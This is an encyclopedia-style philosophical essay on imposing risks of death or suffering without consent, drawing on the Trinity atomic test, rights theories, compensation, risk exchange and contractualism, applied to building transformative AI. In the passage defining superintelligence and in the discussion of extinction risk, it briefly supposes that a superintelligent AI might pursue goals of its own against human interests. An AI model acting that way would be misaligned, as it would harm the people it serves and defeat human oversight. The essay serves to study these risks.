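# Imposing grave risks without consent: suffering, consent and the decision to build transformative AI

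## What it means to put people at risk without their consent

The ethics of risk deals with acts that might harm someone, such as driving a car or running a nuclear reactor. Technologies that put whole populations in danger of death or severe suffering are a particularly hard case, because nobody can ask everyone for consent beforehand. Many people think that imposing such a danger needs a special justification, while others would weigh it like any other harm. The main current example is the decision to build very powerful artificial intelligence. The first test of an atomic bomb is an older example, and a useful one because its outcome is known.

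### The Trinity test

The United States set off that bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in a test code-named Trinity. Three years earlier, the physicist Edward Teller had asked a few colleagues at Berkeley what such a bomb would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and give off energy. If the explosion started these reactions and they heated the surrounding air faster than it could cool, they might spread through the whole atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, describe how J. Robert Oppenheimer, later the director of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train from Berkeley to discuss the danger with the physicist Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who became the laboratory's head of theory, put the probability very low, but his estimate rested on theory because nobody had measured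 how readily nitrogen nuclei react.

In the report that people usually cite, from August 1946, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin compared the energy that nitrogen reactions would produce at each temperature with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation. The losses were always greater, even on generous assumptions about how easily the nuclei react. The three still called further work on the subject "highly desirable", because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. They wrote the report a year after the test, although Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, tells the story as if they had written it before. The people who went ahead in July 1945 had only earlier calculations to rely on.

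Accounts differ on how sure the physicists were. In an interview that Horgan transcribed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe called the idea "absolute nonsense" and said it never occurred to him at the test that the air might catch fire. He also said that Compton, who had not seen the calculations, went on worrying. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton had insisted on a limit to the odds. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives the limit as three in a million, while Horgan gives it as one in three million. Bethe thought Buck had misunderstood Compton altogether. The fear was unfounded, and measurements at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the 1950s showed that nitrogen nuclei fuse even less readily than the 1946 report had assumed.

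Nobody outside the project had a say in any of this. The project's leaders also didn't tell the neighbours about a more ordinary danger, radioactive fallout. According to the National Park Service's *Trinity Test Downwinders*, some ranchers lived 13 miles from the site and tens of thousands of people lived within 50 miles. A press release attributed the flash to an ammunition accident. Fallout landed on vegetables, cattle and the roofs from which many families collected drinking water. People in the surrounding counties later reported leukaemia and other cancers in families with no history of them, but the project had collected no data on civilian exposure that could help establish the cause.

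The atmosphere did not burn, and could not have, but that does not settle whether the people in charge were entitled to go ahead. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) shows why the outcome alone cannot decide the matter. An official decides not to reinforce a bridge before a very heavy transport crosses it, although the bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing. The bridge holds, but hardly anyone would conclude that the decision was right. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, similarly holds that there is something morally wrong with driving drunk or letting a small child play on a cliff, even when no one is hurt.

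In one sense of the word, though, an event that physics rules out was never a risk. Someone who does not know whether a grass snake is poisonous runs no risk of being poisoned by it, because grass snakes have no poison. A moral judgement about Trinity therefore has to depend on the evidence that the physicists had at the time. A handful of people weighed that evidence alone. If Bethe remembered correctly, they had excellent grounds for confidence, and the test was a poor example of gambling with the planet. If Compton's unease was reasonable, they accepted, on behalf of everyone alive, a chance of extinction that they could not rule out.

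### The basic terms

*Risk imposition* is an act that raises the chance of harm to someone else, whether or not the harm occurs. Throwing a brick off a high building without first checking the street is an example. The chance here is the one that the available evidence supports, for the reason shown by the grass snake case.

The *expected value* of an act is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A coin toss that pays €100 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of €50. Häggström supposes that a new AI model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, which gives 8,000 expected deaths. He does not treat that number as decisive, because decision theorists have long disagreed about how to weigh a tiny probability of an enormous loss. Expected value also ignores how risk is distributed among people. Exposing one person to a 90% chance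 of death gives 0.9 expected deaths, while exposing a hundred people to a 1% chance each gives one. A rule that minimises expected deaths must therefore put all the risk on one person, which many people find unfair.

*Informed consent* is agreement by a person who understands the risk and is free to refuse it, as when a patient hears what an operation involves and then signs the form. Consent is *tacit* when silence counts as agreement by convention, as when a patient sees the nurse coming with a syringe and does not protest. *Hypothetical consent* is the claim that a person would agree if asked under suitable conditions, though nobody has asked. Doctors rely on it when they treat an unconscious accident victim. Unlike in the other two cases, the person has done nothing to agree. Someone else has judged what the person would say, and that judgment may be wrong.

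An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A large enough asteroid would pose one. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has some minute chance of setting off events that end in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. An *s-risk* is a risk of severe suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history. Either outcome could happen without the other, since extinction might be painless and a future full of torment might contain many people.

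*Transformative AI* is AI powerful enough to change society as deeply as the industrial revolution did. A system that could do nearly all desk work would qualify, but spreadsheet software, which changed little besides bookkeeping, does not. *Superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, causes the most concern because it might pursue goals of its own against human interests. Expert estimates of that danger vary widely, but the heads of the leading AI companies have spoken of extinction as a possibility.

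### What consent does

Hurd (2009), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, describes the power to change, by an act of will, what other people may do. Simons quotes her line that consent turns "a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake". For example, a surgeon who cuts open a patient's abdomen is providing treatment if the patient has agreed to it, but committing assault if the patient has not, however skilfully the surgeon operates.

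According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a competent adult's refusal normally makes a substantial medical intervention impermissible, even if physicians recommend it, other people would benefit from it, and the patient had agreed several times before changing their mind. There is an exception where third parties would be in serious danger.

Philosophers disagree about why consent has this force, and the disagreement matters when a whole population is put at risk. On one account, consent protects people from harm, because patients usually know and guard their own interests better than doctors do. But protection cannot be its only purpose, because doctors must also respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a transfusion that would save her life. Another account appeals to autonomy, a person's authority over her own life. A less common one appeals to non-domination,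 the idea that nobody should live under another's arbitrary control. An honest and competent safety agency might be able to replace consent if protection were all that mattered, but it would be a much poorer substitute if the point of consent is to keep people out of one another's power.

Consent also works differently when a risk affects many people. A patient who refuses an operation stops only that operation, but if every resident of a town could veto every risk, a single objector could keep all cars off the road. Häggström also cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's point that a procedure individuals cannot opt out of should not be called informed consent. Häggström concludes that the medical idea does not carry over to engineering projects that affect a whole society, and that AI companies need democratic consent instead, which some campaigners now demand.

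### Who has not consented

Trinity exposed three groups who had not agreed to anything, and each raises a different problem.

Officials knew where the ranchers and townspeople lived and could have asked them, but chose secrecy. Someone who imposes a risk on people they could have asked needs an excuse for not asking as well as a justification for the risk itself. Wartime secrecy may or may not have been a good enough excuse. Most adults now alive could also be asked about the risks of AI. Häggström remarks that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has sought permission from few or none of the eight billion people whose lives may be at stake.

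Other beings cannot give or refuse consent. Infants drank the same cistern water as their parents, and the fallout burned cattle. When patients cannot decide for themselves, doctors turn to a proxy, such as a relative, or to instructions the patient wrote earlier. A parent can speak for an infant in roughly this way, but it is much less clear who could speak for a cow, since the owner's interest is partly in selling it. Some AI systems may one day belong in this group too, if they turn out to have experiences or interests that an act could harm. They could answer when asked, but their makers would have trained them to answer, so it would be hard to know how much weight to give a "yes".

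Some of the people put at risk do not yet exist. A child conceived in New Mexico in 1946 could not have agreed to the test the year before, but could have suffered from it. Extinction raises a stranger problem, because it would prevent future people from ever living. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom of 10<sup>16</sup> potential future humans on Earth. If that number replaces the present population in the calculation above, a one-in-a-million risk yields 10 billion expected deaths instead of 8,000. Most of those "deaths" are lives that would never begin, and philosophers disagree about whether that is a loss to anyone. Hypothetical consent is of little help, because the decision itself may determine which people will exist, and therefore whose consent to imagine.

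### The weight of suffering and the weight of missing consent

Arguments about imposing grave risks without consent often conflate two claims, though a person can accept either without the other. The first is that severe suffering matters especially, so benefits elsewhere do not easily make up for it. The second is that imposing a risk is worse when the person exposed to it has not agreed.

Knutsson imagines an old hermit, with no family or friends, who swims for pleasure and may drown. The possible harm is as grave as it would be for anyone else, yet nobody wrongs him. Handling a stranger's shoes against her will, by contrast, is a small wrong that causes almost no suffering. An instant and painless end of the human race would more sharply separate concern for suffering from concern for consent. Someone who cared only about suffering would find little to object to, while someone who cared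 about consent would object because billions of people had not agreed to it. And a person who gave great weight to suffering and no weight to consent might willingly force a risk on a few people to spare many others from torment.

In another of Knutsson's examples, a driver speeds to hospital with an injured passenger who will otherwise face chronic pain, and slightly endangers pedestrians on the way. This seems right to him, but driving the same way only to make someone's pleasure more intense seems unjustifiable. The pedestrians have not consented in either case, and only the purpose of the risk differs. He calls the extra pleasure a *pure benefit*, one that adds something good without preventing or relieving anything bad. In his view, the worst kind of risk imposition is to risk extreme suffering for someone who has not consented, for the sake of another person's pure benefit.

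A case from Häggström shows how the severity of a harm and the lack of consent combine. A passenger is in a taxi with two close family members when a canal bridge ahead begins to lift. The impatient driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. If a hundred such taxis tried it, they would save about eight hours in total, and on average four people would die. The passenger declines, and Häggström expects every sane reader to do the same.

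So far the only objection to the jump is the harm it risks, because the driver has asked his passengers and will accept a refusal. If he accelerates without asking, the odds stay the same, but he has also taken a decision that belonged to them. Three adults who agreed to the jump would be foolish, but they would have much less to complain about. If a passenger were bleeding to death, five minutes might matter a great deal, and a driver who jumped without asking would at least have a defence. The more serious the harm, the better the reason he needs, and he needs a better one still if his passengers haven't consented. In Häggström's version the harm is death. People who give special weight to suffering would object even more strongly if the crash would leave the family in lasting agony.

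In August 2025, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, Häggström compared the driver with Altman. He named three differences: nobody has reliable probabilities for AI, the stakes are vastly larger, and the driver at least asks. He thinks all three are reasons for Altman to show more restraint than the driver. The point about asking is the hardest to dispute. Larger stakes can also favour release, since a useful AI model offers far more than five minutes, and an unknown probability might be well below 1%. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month and no such catastrophe followed. This is some evidence about how dangerous the model was, but, as with Trinity, it does not show that the company was entitled to decide for everyone.

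### Five positions

People who have thought about such decisions hold, roughly, one of five positions.

- Each person has a right that others not subject them to a risk of harm, a right that many philosophers accept according to Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, although they have great trouble saying exactly what it forbids.
- A risk is permissible only if one can justify it to each person who bears it, so that a large sum of benefits to others is not enough.
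- Severe suffering outweighs benefits that nobody asked for, above all when those who would suffer are not those who would gain.
- The right choice is the one with the greatest total expected good, counting the people who will live in the future as well as those alive now.
- Holding back is a gamble too, because people will go on dying from causes that advanced AI might have prevented; the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, as Häggström reports, would accept some chance of extinction from AI in the hope that it would save humanity from other threats.

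## The view that people have a right not to be put at risk

People who believe in a right not to be put at risk think each person has the final say over dangers to her own life. Even a large benefit to other people does not entitle them to risk her life. She can waive the right by consenting, as a climber does when she ties herself to a partner. If she has not consented, whoever endangers her needs a stronger justification than that the benefits outweigh the harms.

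### Why benefits to others are not enough

The best-known argument comes from Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. People accept some costs for a greater good in their own lives, such as an hour at the dentist's to avoid worse pain later. But a society consists of separate people with one life each, and when some lose so that others gain, nothing makes up the loss to those who bore it, even if the total good is higher. Nozick therefore treats rights as *side constraints*, limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however good the goal is. On this view, a person may not violate one right even to prevent several violations by others. He leaves open whether the limits still hold when only a violation could avert "catastrophic moral horror".

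Suppose that an AI company expects its next model to cure diseases that kill millions of people a year, and puts the chance that the model kills everyone at Häggström's one in a million. Judged by expected deaths alone, building the model looks clearly worthwhile. A believer in side constraints would object that many of those who might die are healthy and have not agreed to give up some of their own safety for the patients' recovery. The exception for catastrophes could still permit building the model if advanced AI were the only way to prevent an equally bad disaster.

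Some laws reflect a similar idea. American health and safety rules often require more precaution than cost-benefit analysis would support, and critics call them irrational for that reason. Keating defends the rules in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*. He argues that avoiding harm takes priority over providing benefits because of people's autonomy.

To show that risk can infringe a right even without injury, Smith describes a man, A, who plays Russian roulette on B while B is asleep. The chamber turns out to be empty, and B never learns what happened. A has plainly acted badly, but B could also complain that A infringed his rights. No amount of pleasure for A or an audience could have justified pulling the trigger. A bystander could justifiably have used force, even extreme force, to stop A, and a court could justifiably punish A severely. Acts that are merely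 foolish or unkind do not normally warrant such responses.

### Whether a risk that never causes injury wrongs anyone

B has lost nothing he would notice, so it is not obvious what A has done to him. The answer matters for AI because, if a company risks everyone's life and nothing goes wrong, people who think we wrong others only by injuring them will say that nobody has a complaint. The victim of a careless driver can sue after the crash, but a complaint about extinction is useful only beforehand, because nobody will be left to make it afterwards.

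In "Imposing Risks", the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson distinguishes causing an injury from imposing a risk of one. She imagines turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. She thinks she ought not to have caused the death, but that it was permissible to turn on the stove. One objection is that these judgements are inconsistent, since she caused the death by turning on the stove. If Thomson is right, however, the neighbour's right not to be killed does not automatically give him a right that nobody light a stove next door, so a right against risk would need a separate basis.

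Oberdiek (2017), in *Imposing Risk*, bases this right on autonomy, which he takes to require a range of acceptable options. In a 2018 review for Jotwell, Simons explains Oberdiek's comparison with a trap. A trap in a field takes away the option of stepping there safely, even if the walker never learns of it and never steps there. A reckless driver likewise takes away a safe option from a motorist in the next lane, for whom a small turn of the wheel would now be fatal. Simons finds the idea attractive in some cases and adds an example from John Locke, in which a man happily stays in a room talking to a friend, unaware that someone has locked the door. The man stays voluntarily even though he could not have left.

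Other cases fit Oberdiek's theory badly. A surgeon accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient, where it could cause fatal bleeding at any time, whatever the patient does. None of her options has become less safe than the others, yet the surgeon has obviously put her in danger. Simons also imagines sitting in a chair while someone fires a gun that will kill him only if he keeps still, and compares this with a contraption that will kill him if he moves at all. The theory should count the contraption as the graver interference because it removes every option except sitting still, but the gun is much worse for someone who was going to sit still anyway.

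The sudden extinction of humanity would be like the sponge case. Nobody could avoid it by staying at home or moving to another country, so a loss of safe options explains little of what is wrong with risking it. Oberdiek could answer that such a threat makes long-term plans, such as having children or saving for old age, less secure. That is true, but the plans are less secure because the people who made them might die, and the danger of death seems objectionable whether or not they had plans.

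Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, makes a similar objection with the case of someone who shoots at a person in a coma. The victim had no freedom of movement to lose. In Placani's view, the gunman treats the victim as a target and so denies the victim's equal moral standing. This sets back an interest in dignity that the victim already has, before anyone knows whether the bullet will hit. She concludes that the risk is both a wrong and a harm. Heidi Hurd had argued that such claims are circular, because a risk is always a risk of some wrong and cannot itself be that wrong. Placani replies that the harm in the act of aiming is distinct from any injury that may follow, and that the gunman does this harm as soon as he aims and fires.

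But Placani's argument covers only people who mean to cause harm. She describes a man who puts obstacles on the course of a drag race to make it more exciting, and who would be devastated if anyone got hurt. The argument does not cover him, because he intends the risk but not the injury. The Los Alamos physicists did not even want the risk of burning the atmosphere, and AI developers do not want the risk of extinction, so it does not cover them either. Placani thinks reckless and negligent acts can also offend against dignity, but she does not work out which ones do.

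Stephen Perry, one of the philosophers she opposes, accepts that a risk may be a wrong but denies that it can be a harm. He rejects the argument that risk is harmful because people want not to be at risk. People can like or dislike almost anything, he answers, and some like danger, so the argument would make risk harmful only to those who mind it. Asking what a perfectly informed person would want does not help much, because such a person would know whether the gun was about to fire and would see no risk, only an injury that will or won't happen. A defender could reply that someone may know everything about the odds without knowing the outcome. Even so, most people seem to dislike being at risk because they do not want to get hurt, and B did not get hurt. *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* takes a position in between, concluding that risk is itself harmful in a narrow range of cases,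 so harm cannot be the general explanation of why imposing it is wrong.

This dispute does not rule out such a right, because the right requires only that imposing a risk can wrong someone, which Perry does not deny. But there is still no good account of what the wrong is in cases like AI, where nobody wants anyone to die and nobody loses any visible options. The simplest candidate, from the taxi example, is that the developer, like a driver who jumps without asking, has made a decision that belonged to other people.

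### The paralysis problem

The right not to be put at risk is difficult to apply to ordinary life. In Smith's example, A presses down the lever of his toaster, creating a tiny chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills his neighbour B.

1. Each person has a right that nobody else expose her to any risk of harm without her consent.
2. Nearly every act creates some risk for somebody, and often for a great many people.
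3. Nobody could obtain the consent of all those people beforehand.
4. Nobody may ever infringe a right.
5. Therefore nearly every act is wrong.

Philosophers call this the *paralysis problem*. According to a research project at Stockholm University, it is especially severe for Nozick because he treats rights as absolute and considers the right against a risk as strong as the right against the harm. On this view, making toast, which carries a small risk of starting a fire, infringes rights as seriously as arson does.

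This argument would rule out building a superintelligence, but it would also rule out driving an ambulance, so it doesn't help an opponent of AI. Anyone who thinks that the AI developer infringes people's rights but the ambulance driver does not needs a version of the right under which the two cases differ.

### A probability threshold

The simplest change is to say that people have a right only against risks above a certain size. Thomson thought some such line was necessary. Ordinary Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death, would then still infringe a right, but making toast would not.

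Smith uses examples from earlier writers to set out two difficulties with drawing any line. Suppose the line is a one in 500,000 chance of death. A picks at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, spins the cylinder and fires at B's head. The chance of killing B is one in 600,000, which is below the line, so A has not infringed B's right. Yet it seems that B would be justified in defending himself by force, and that A's enjoyment would not excuse firing.

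The other difficulty concerns risks spread over many people. Suppose A has a toxic chemical to get rid of. If he tips it into a pond he shares with B, B has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposure to a harmful amount. If he tips it into a river, each of a million people downstream has a one-in-a-million chance. With the same threshold, A infringes B's right if he uses the pond but infringes nobody's right if he uses the river. But if the chances are independent, the probability that using the river harms at least one person is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or about 63%. The threshold therefore favours the choice far more likely to hurt someone.

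Nozick considered the proposal that an act violates a person's right if the harm to her, multiplied by its probability, exceeds some fixed value. The worse the harm, the lower the permitted probability would be. He saw that the natural-rights tradition provides no such value, because it holds that stealing even a penny or a pin violates a right. If the value were one cent, and a life counted as a loss of €10 million, an act would violate a person's right if it exposed her to a risk of death of more than one in a billion.

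A limit on each person's risk of death doesn't distinguish a risk of extinction from a risk of separate deaths. Suppose one technology gives each of eight billion people a separate one-in-a-million chance of death, so it will almost certainly kill about 8,000 of them. A second has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone at once, and will almost certainly kill nobody. Each person's risk is the same, and a limit of one in 500,000 would permit both technologies. Someone who thinks losing everyone at once is much worse has to find the reason outside individual rights. Small risks also add up. A hundred releases of the second technology would carry a combined risk of about one in 10,000, although no single release exceeded the limit.

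These difficulties matter less if the danger from AI is as large as some experts fear, because a 5% chance of death would exceed any plausible threshold. The dispute is then about how large the risk is. Oberdiek holds that the relevant risk is the one a reasonable person would recognise after investigating with proper care, so a developer who had never looked into the danger could not excuse himself by saying he believed it was low. He also says that people who impose risks must give them their "gravest characterization". For a coal miner in West Virginia, that is the danger of being a miner, which is greater than the danger of living in coal country. Simons asks how far to take this, since careless miners and miners in poor health face even greater dangers. Superintelligence has no earlier record to consult. It looks fairly safe if it is classed with new software and very dangerous if it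 is classed with the arrival of a more capable species, and Oberdiek's rule seems to favour the second description.

Smith would keep a threshold but base it on whether the harm, if it happened, would need a special explanation, rather than on how probable it is. A toaster fire that killed B would need one, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak, along with some reason why A did not put out the fire. B's death in the game with 100,000 revolvers would not, because the bullet had to be in one of them. On this measure the game is dangerous however many revolvers there are. The proposal also changes the verdict in the river case. If it would need no special explanation for someone downstream to fall ill, there must be at least one person whose illness would need none, and that person has a complaint.

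This proposal distinguishes the toast case from the roulette case better than any probability does, but it doesn't settle the case of AI. If the Trinity test had ignited the atmosphere, that would have needed a special explanation, because the physicists would have had to be badly wrong about nitrogen. Some people think that a far more capable system with goals of its own would normally push humans aside, so extinction would need no special explanation. Others expect engineers to test and correct such systems as they do aircraft, so extinction would need an explanation of what had failed. On the first view, building the system would gravely infringe people's right not to be put at risk, while on the second it might not infringe that right at all.

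### A duty to compensate

Another way out of paralysis, defended by David McCarthy, is to keep the right against every risk, however small, but accept that infringing a right is sometimes permissible. In his example, as Smith reports it, someone falls suddenly ill and can survive only by taking a drug from another person's stock, with no time to ask. Taking the drug infringes the owner's right, but it is permissible because the reason is strong enough. Most people would add that he should replace the drug afterwards.

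A has no comparable reason for making toast. If wanting toast can justify infringing B's right, the right cannot be worth much. Philosophers call this objection the *cheapening of rights*. McCarthy also has to explain why roulette is so much worse than making toast when both infringe B's right. He says that the roulette player intends the risk. Smith replies with a case in which A's toaster is broken and a third party offers him toast if he will play the game with 100,000 revolvers on B. A wants only the toast, but his act is hardly better than in the original game.

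Compensation might make small infringements acceptable, if A paid B for them. Nozick distinguished paying only the people who get hurt from paying everyone who was put in danger. Neither works well as a general licence to impose risks. Paying only the injured leaves everyone else uncompensated for their fear. Someone may think a stranger lucky to have collected $2,000 after slipping and breaking an arm, but he would spend the month in fear if told that another person might break his own arm during it, even with the same sum promised. Paying everyone in danger would be fairer, but finding them and calculating what each is owed would cost far more than the risks themselves. Requiring A to do this before acting would bring back the problem of paralysis.

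Death is even harder to compensate, because the victim cannot receive the money. Nozick suggested that the law could award a payment to the estates of people killed by risky acts, and that each person could sell the right to that payment while alive, to a company that bought many such rights. If the payment were €10 million and the chance of death one in a million, the right would sell for up to €10. But nobody would pay today for a right to compensation in the event of extinction, because no estates, courts or buyers would survive to collect or enforce it. A company that endangered all of humanity would therefore pay only for accidents that left survivors.

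The remaining option is to pay all eight billion people in advance. If each would accept €10 for a one-in-a-million chance of death, the total would be €80 billion, which a few very large companies could raise together. At the same rate, a 1% chance of death would require €100,000 each, or €800 trillion in total, several times what the world economy produces in a year. Some people would refuse at any price, and sending them the money anyway would not mean they had consented.

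The compensation approach does have implications for AI developers. Nozick observed that if some injuries are beyond compensation, a rule that permits risky acts only on condition of compensation in effect forbids acts that risk those injuries. Extinction is the clearest example of such an injury. A developer would also have little claim to payment for stopping. Nozick thought that people seriously disadvantaged by a safety rule, such as an epileptic who may not drive, may be owed something, but he denied that a factory's neighbours must reimburse its owner for giving up a profitable but dangerous process. However, the compensation rule forbids an extinction risk of one in a trillion just as it forbids one of 10%, so on its own it brings back the original problem for any act with the slightest chance of ending the world.

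### Fair exchanges of risk

Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, observes that most moral theories deal with acts whose outcomes are known. He argues that adding a rule for combining the values and probabilities of possible outcomes does not solve the problem of how to judge risky acts. He starts instead from a *prima facie* right not to be exposed to risk, meaning one that holds unless something defeats it. An equitable social system of risk-taking can defeat this right if it works to the advantage of the person exposed.

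Driving is the simplest case, since motorists endanger one another but nearly everyone is better off than if nobody drove. Hansson extends the idea to exchanges of different kinds, so that a person may accept danger from a factory in return for medicines or electricity. The fairness requirement rules out arrangements that leave a person only slightly better off while others put most of the danger on her and keep most of the gains. This approach solves the paralysis problem more naturally than a threshold does. A may make toast because B may too. The roulette player can't use this defence, because B gains nothing from a practice of firing revolvers at sleeping people.

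Charles Fried had made a similar proposal, in which people agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death and each gains the freedom to pursue their own ends. Nozick objected that children who die from those risks never get the benefit. It does not help them that every adult faced the same risk in childhood, or that the children who survive will one day be able to drive.

The exchange is much more lopsided in the development of advanced AI. Almost any adult can learn to drive, but only a few firms can build a system that might kill everyone, and a farmer in Malawi has no way to expose their directors to a comparable risk. The firms also choose how much danger to accept, and their owners would receive a large share of the profits. The arrangement may leave the farmer a little better off, perhaps through better weather forecasts, but it is hard to call it equitable if the owners become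 enormously rich.

The reply is that those exposed would benefit too. People who will never make a vaccine still gain from vaccines, and they do not usually think that the manufacturer's profit makes the exchange unfair. A cure for malaria could be worth more to the farmer than to any director. Oberdiek offers a broader version of this reply. He takes the contractualist view that a risk is permissible if nobody could reasonably reject the principle allowing it. In response to the objection that this would forbid too much, he asks people to consider every activity with the same combination of risks and benefits. The Amish, who reject modern transport, do not benefit from cars, but they benefit from living where people may take moderate risks for worthwhile ends. Simons finds this promising but worries that it still relies indirectly on adding up everyone's benefits.

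This reasoning works less well for extinction. A general permission to take moderate risks helps almost everyone, because people use it all the time and each accident leaves most of the world intact. A general permission to impose a 1% risk of human extinction would help very few people, and if they used it a dozen times, the combined risk would be about 11%. The farmer has good reason to accept a world with cars, but that does not commit him to accepting a permission to risk extinction.

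So the benefit to the people exposed has to come from AI itself, and it would vary greatly. A woman with an incurable cancer might gain decades from a medical breakthrough and lose only months if the worst happened. A healthy child could lose a whole lifetime. Someone whose job disappears could end up worse off even if the technology never hurt anyone. Large gains to humanity as a whole would not meet Hansson's condition for the person who loses her job, unless some of those gains reached her through taxes, public services or some other arrangement. Firms could help by committing, before they take the risk, to share their profits. Even a generous share might not satisfy a person who would rather have neither the benefits nor the danger, because she would still be exposed to the risk if she refused to use the product.

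## The view that a risk must be justifiable to each person who bears it

*Contractualism* is the theory that an act is wrong if somebody it affects could reasonably reject any principle allowing it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave the theory its best-known form in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Contractualists agree with believers in rights that a large sum of benefits to other people cannot by itself justify endangering someone. But they judge each person's complaint by comparing it with other people's. A woman who wants neither the benefits of advanced AI nor its dangers has a complaint against the companies building it. Whether her complaint shows that the companies are acting wrongly depends on what complaints other people would have if the companies stopped.

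### Comparing complaints

A contractualist judges an act by comparing the general principles that people could adopt for situations of that kind. Each person may object to a principle because of what living under it does to her. According to *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019), Scanlon's examples of good grounds for objecting include bodily injury, being unable to rely on other people's assurances, and having no control over one's own body. She can combine several grounds into one stronger objection, but she can't add other people's objections to her own or object that the world would contain less happiness overall. Rejecting a principle is unreasonable if every alternative would put a much greater burden on somebody else. The right principle is therefore the one whose strongest objection from any one person is weaker than the strongest such objection to each alternative.

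In one of Scanlon's examples, Jones has had an accident in a television transmitter room and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him requires interrupting a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes. Scanlon would rescue him however many millions are watching, because no viewer loses more than a quarter of an hour of football. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) explains why the disappointments don't add up by quoting C. S. Lewis, who wrote that when two people in a room each have a toothache of intensity x, "no one is suffering 2x".

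Scanlon uses numbers to break ties between equally serious complaints, so he would save two people from death rather than one. But a strict ban on adding up complaints means saving one person from death rather than a hundred from paralysis, which many people find hard to accept.

All this assumes that everyone knows who will suffer what. When they don't, contractualists disagree about which complaints to compare. *Ex ante* contractualists judge a principle by each person's prospects beforehand, so they weight a complaint about a possible harm by the probability of that harm. *Ex post* contractualists judge it by the harms that people end up suffering. If somebody is going to die, they give her complaint full weight even though nobody knows yet who she is.

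### Three vaccines

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, illustrates the difference with a virus that will kill one million children unless they are vaccinated. There is capacity to produce only one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | What happens to the children | Each child's prospects beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All survive, but each has one leg paralysed for life | Certain survival with a paralysed leg |
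| 2 | About 1,000 die and the rest are unharmed | A 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, independent of the other children |
| 3 | 999,000 are unharmed and 1,000 die | Certain death for 1,000 children whose names the doctors know, and full health for the others |

Rüger scores a life in full health at 10, a life with one paralysed leg at 8, and death at 0. Vaccine 2 gives each child an expected score of 0.999 × 10, or 9.99, compared with 8 for Vaccine 1. Every child's prospects are better, so on the ex ante view nobody can reasonably object to Vaccine 2. If the doctors choose Vaccine 3 over Vaccine 1, each of the 1,000 children certain to die loses 8 points, while no other child gains more than 2. Ex ante contractualists therefore prefer Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3.

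Ex post contractualists consider how the children's lives will turn out. The probability that Vaccine 2 saves all of them is 0.999<sup>1,000,000</sup>, a decimal point followed by more than 400 zeros, so at least one child will die. That child ends up 8 points worse off than under Vaccine 1, while choosing Vaccine 1 instead leaves no child more than 2 points worse off. On this view the doctors must choose Vaccine 1 and leave a million children on crutches. Ex post contractualists also see little difference between Vaccines 2 and 3, since children die either way.

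Most people would probably choose Vaccine 2. Frick supports this choice by imagining a single patient, Clara. Anyone who cared about her would give her Vaccine 2, and if she were unlucky, she would have no reason to complain. The same reasoning applies to each of the other children, so the doctors can tell every family that they did what was best for that child on the available evidence. This argument relies on the *ex ante Pareto principle*, according to which we should choose an option if it gives every person better prospects than any other option does. Scanlon originally defended the ex post version of the justifiability view, but has since accepted the ex ante version.

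### Known and unknown victims

The usual objection to ex ante reasoning is that it gives too little protection to victims whom nobody can name. Suikkanen repeats a case from Sophia Reibetanz Moreau in which a hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains an unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to hit it. A villager could remove the mine but would catch pneumonia in the bad weather. The victim's injury will be ten times as bad as pneumonia, but each labourer has only a one in a hundred chance of suffering it, so his ex ante complaint is a tenth as strong as the villager's. Ex ante reasoning therefore allows the villager to leave the mine in place. Reibetanz Moreau thinks this is wrong, because the villager knows that a real person will be maimed, and not knowing his name is no reason to discount his injury.

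Ex ante contractualism gives far more protection to people whose names are known. In another of Frick's cases, a miner called Gareth is trapped underground, and rescuing him would use up money that could cut the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3% to 1%. Gareth has the strongest complaint, because he faces near-certain death and each of the others faces only two extra percentage points of risk. His complaint would still be the strongest if there were a million other miners, even though about 20,000 more of them would die if he were rescued. Frick accepts that this goes too far. He suggests that contractualism is only part of morality and that people's well-being in general should sometimes override it. Rüger replies that if ex ante contractualists may borrow from other theories whenever their own gives the wrong answer, so may ex post contractualists.

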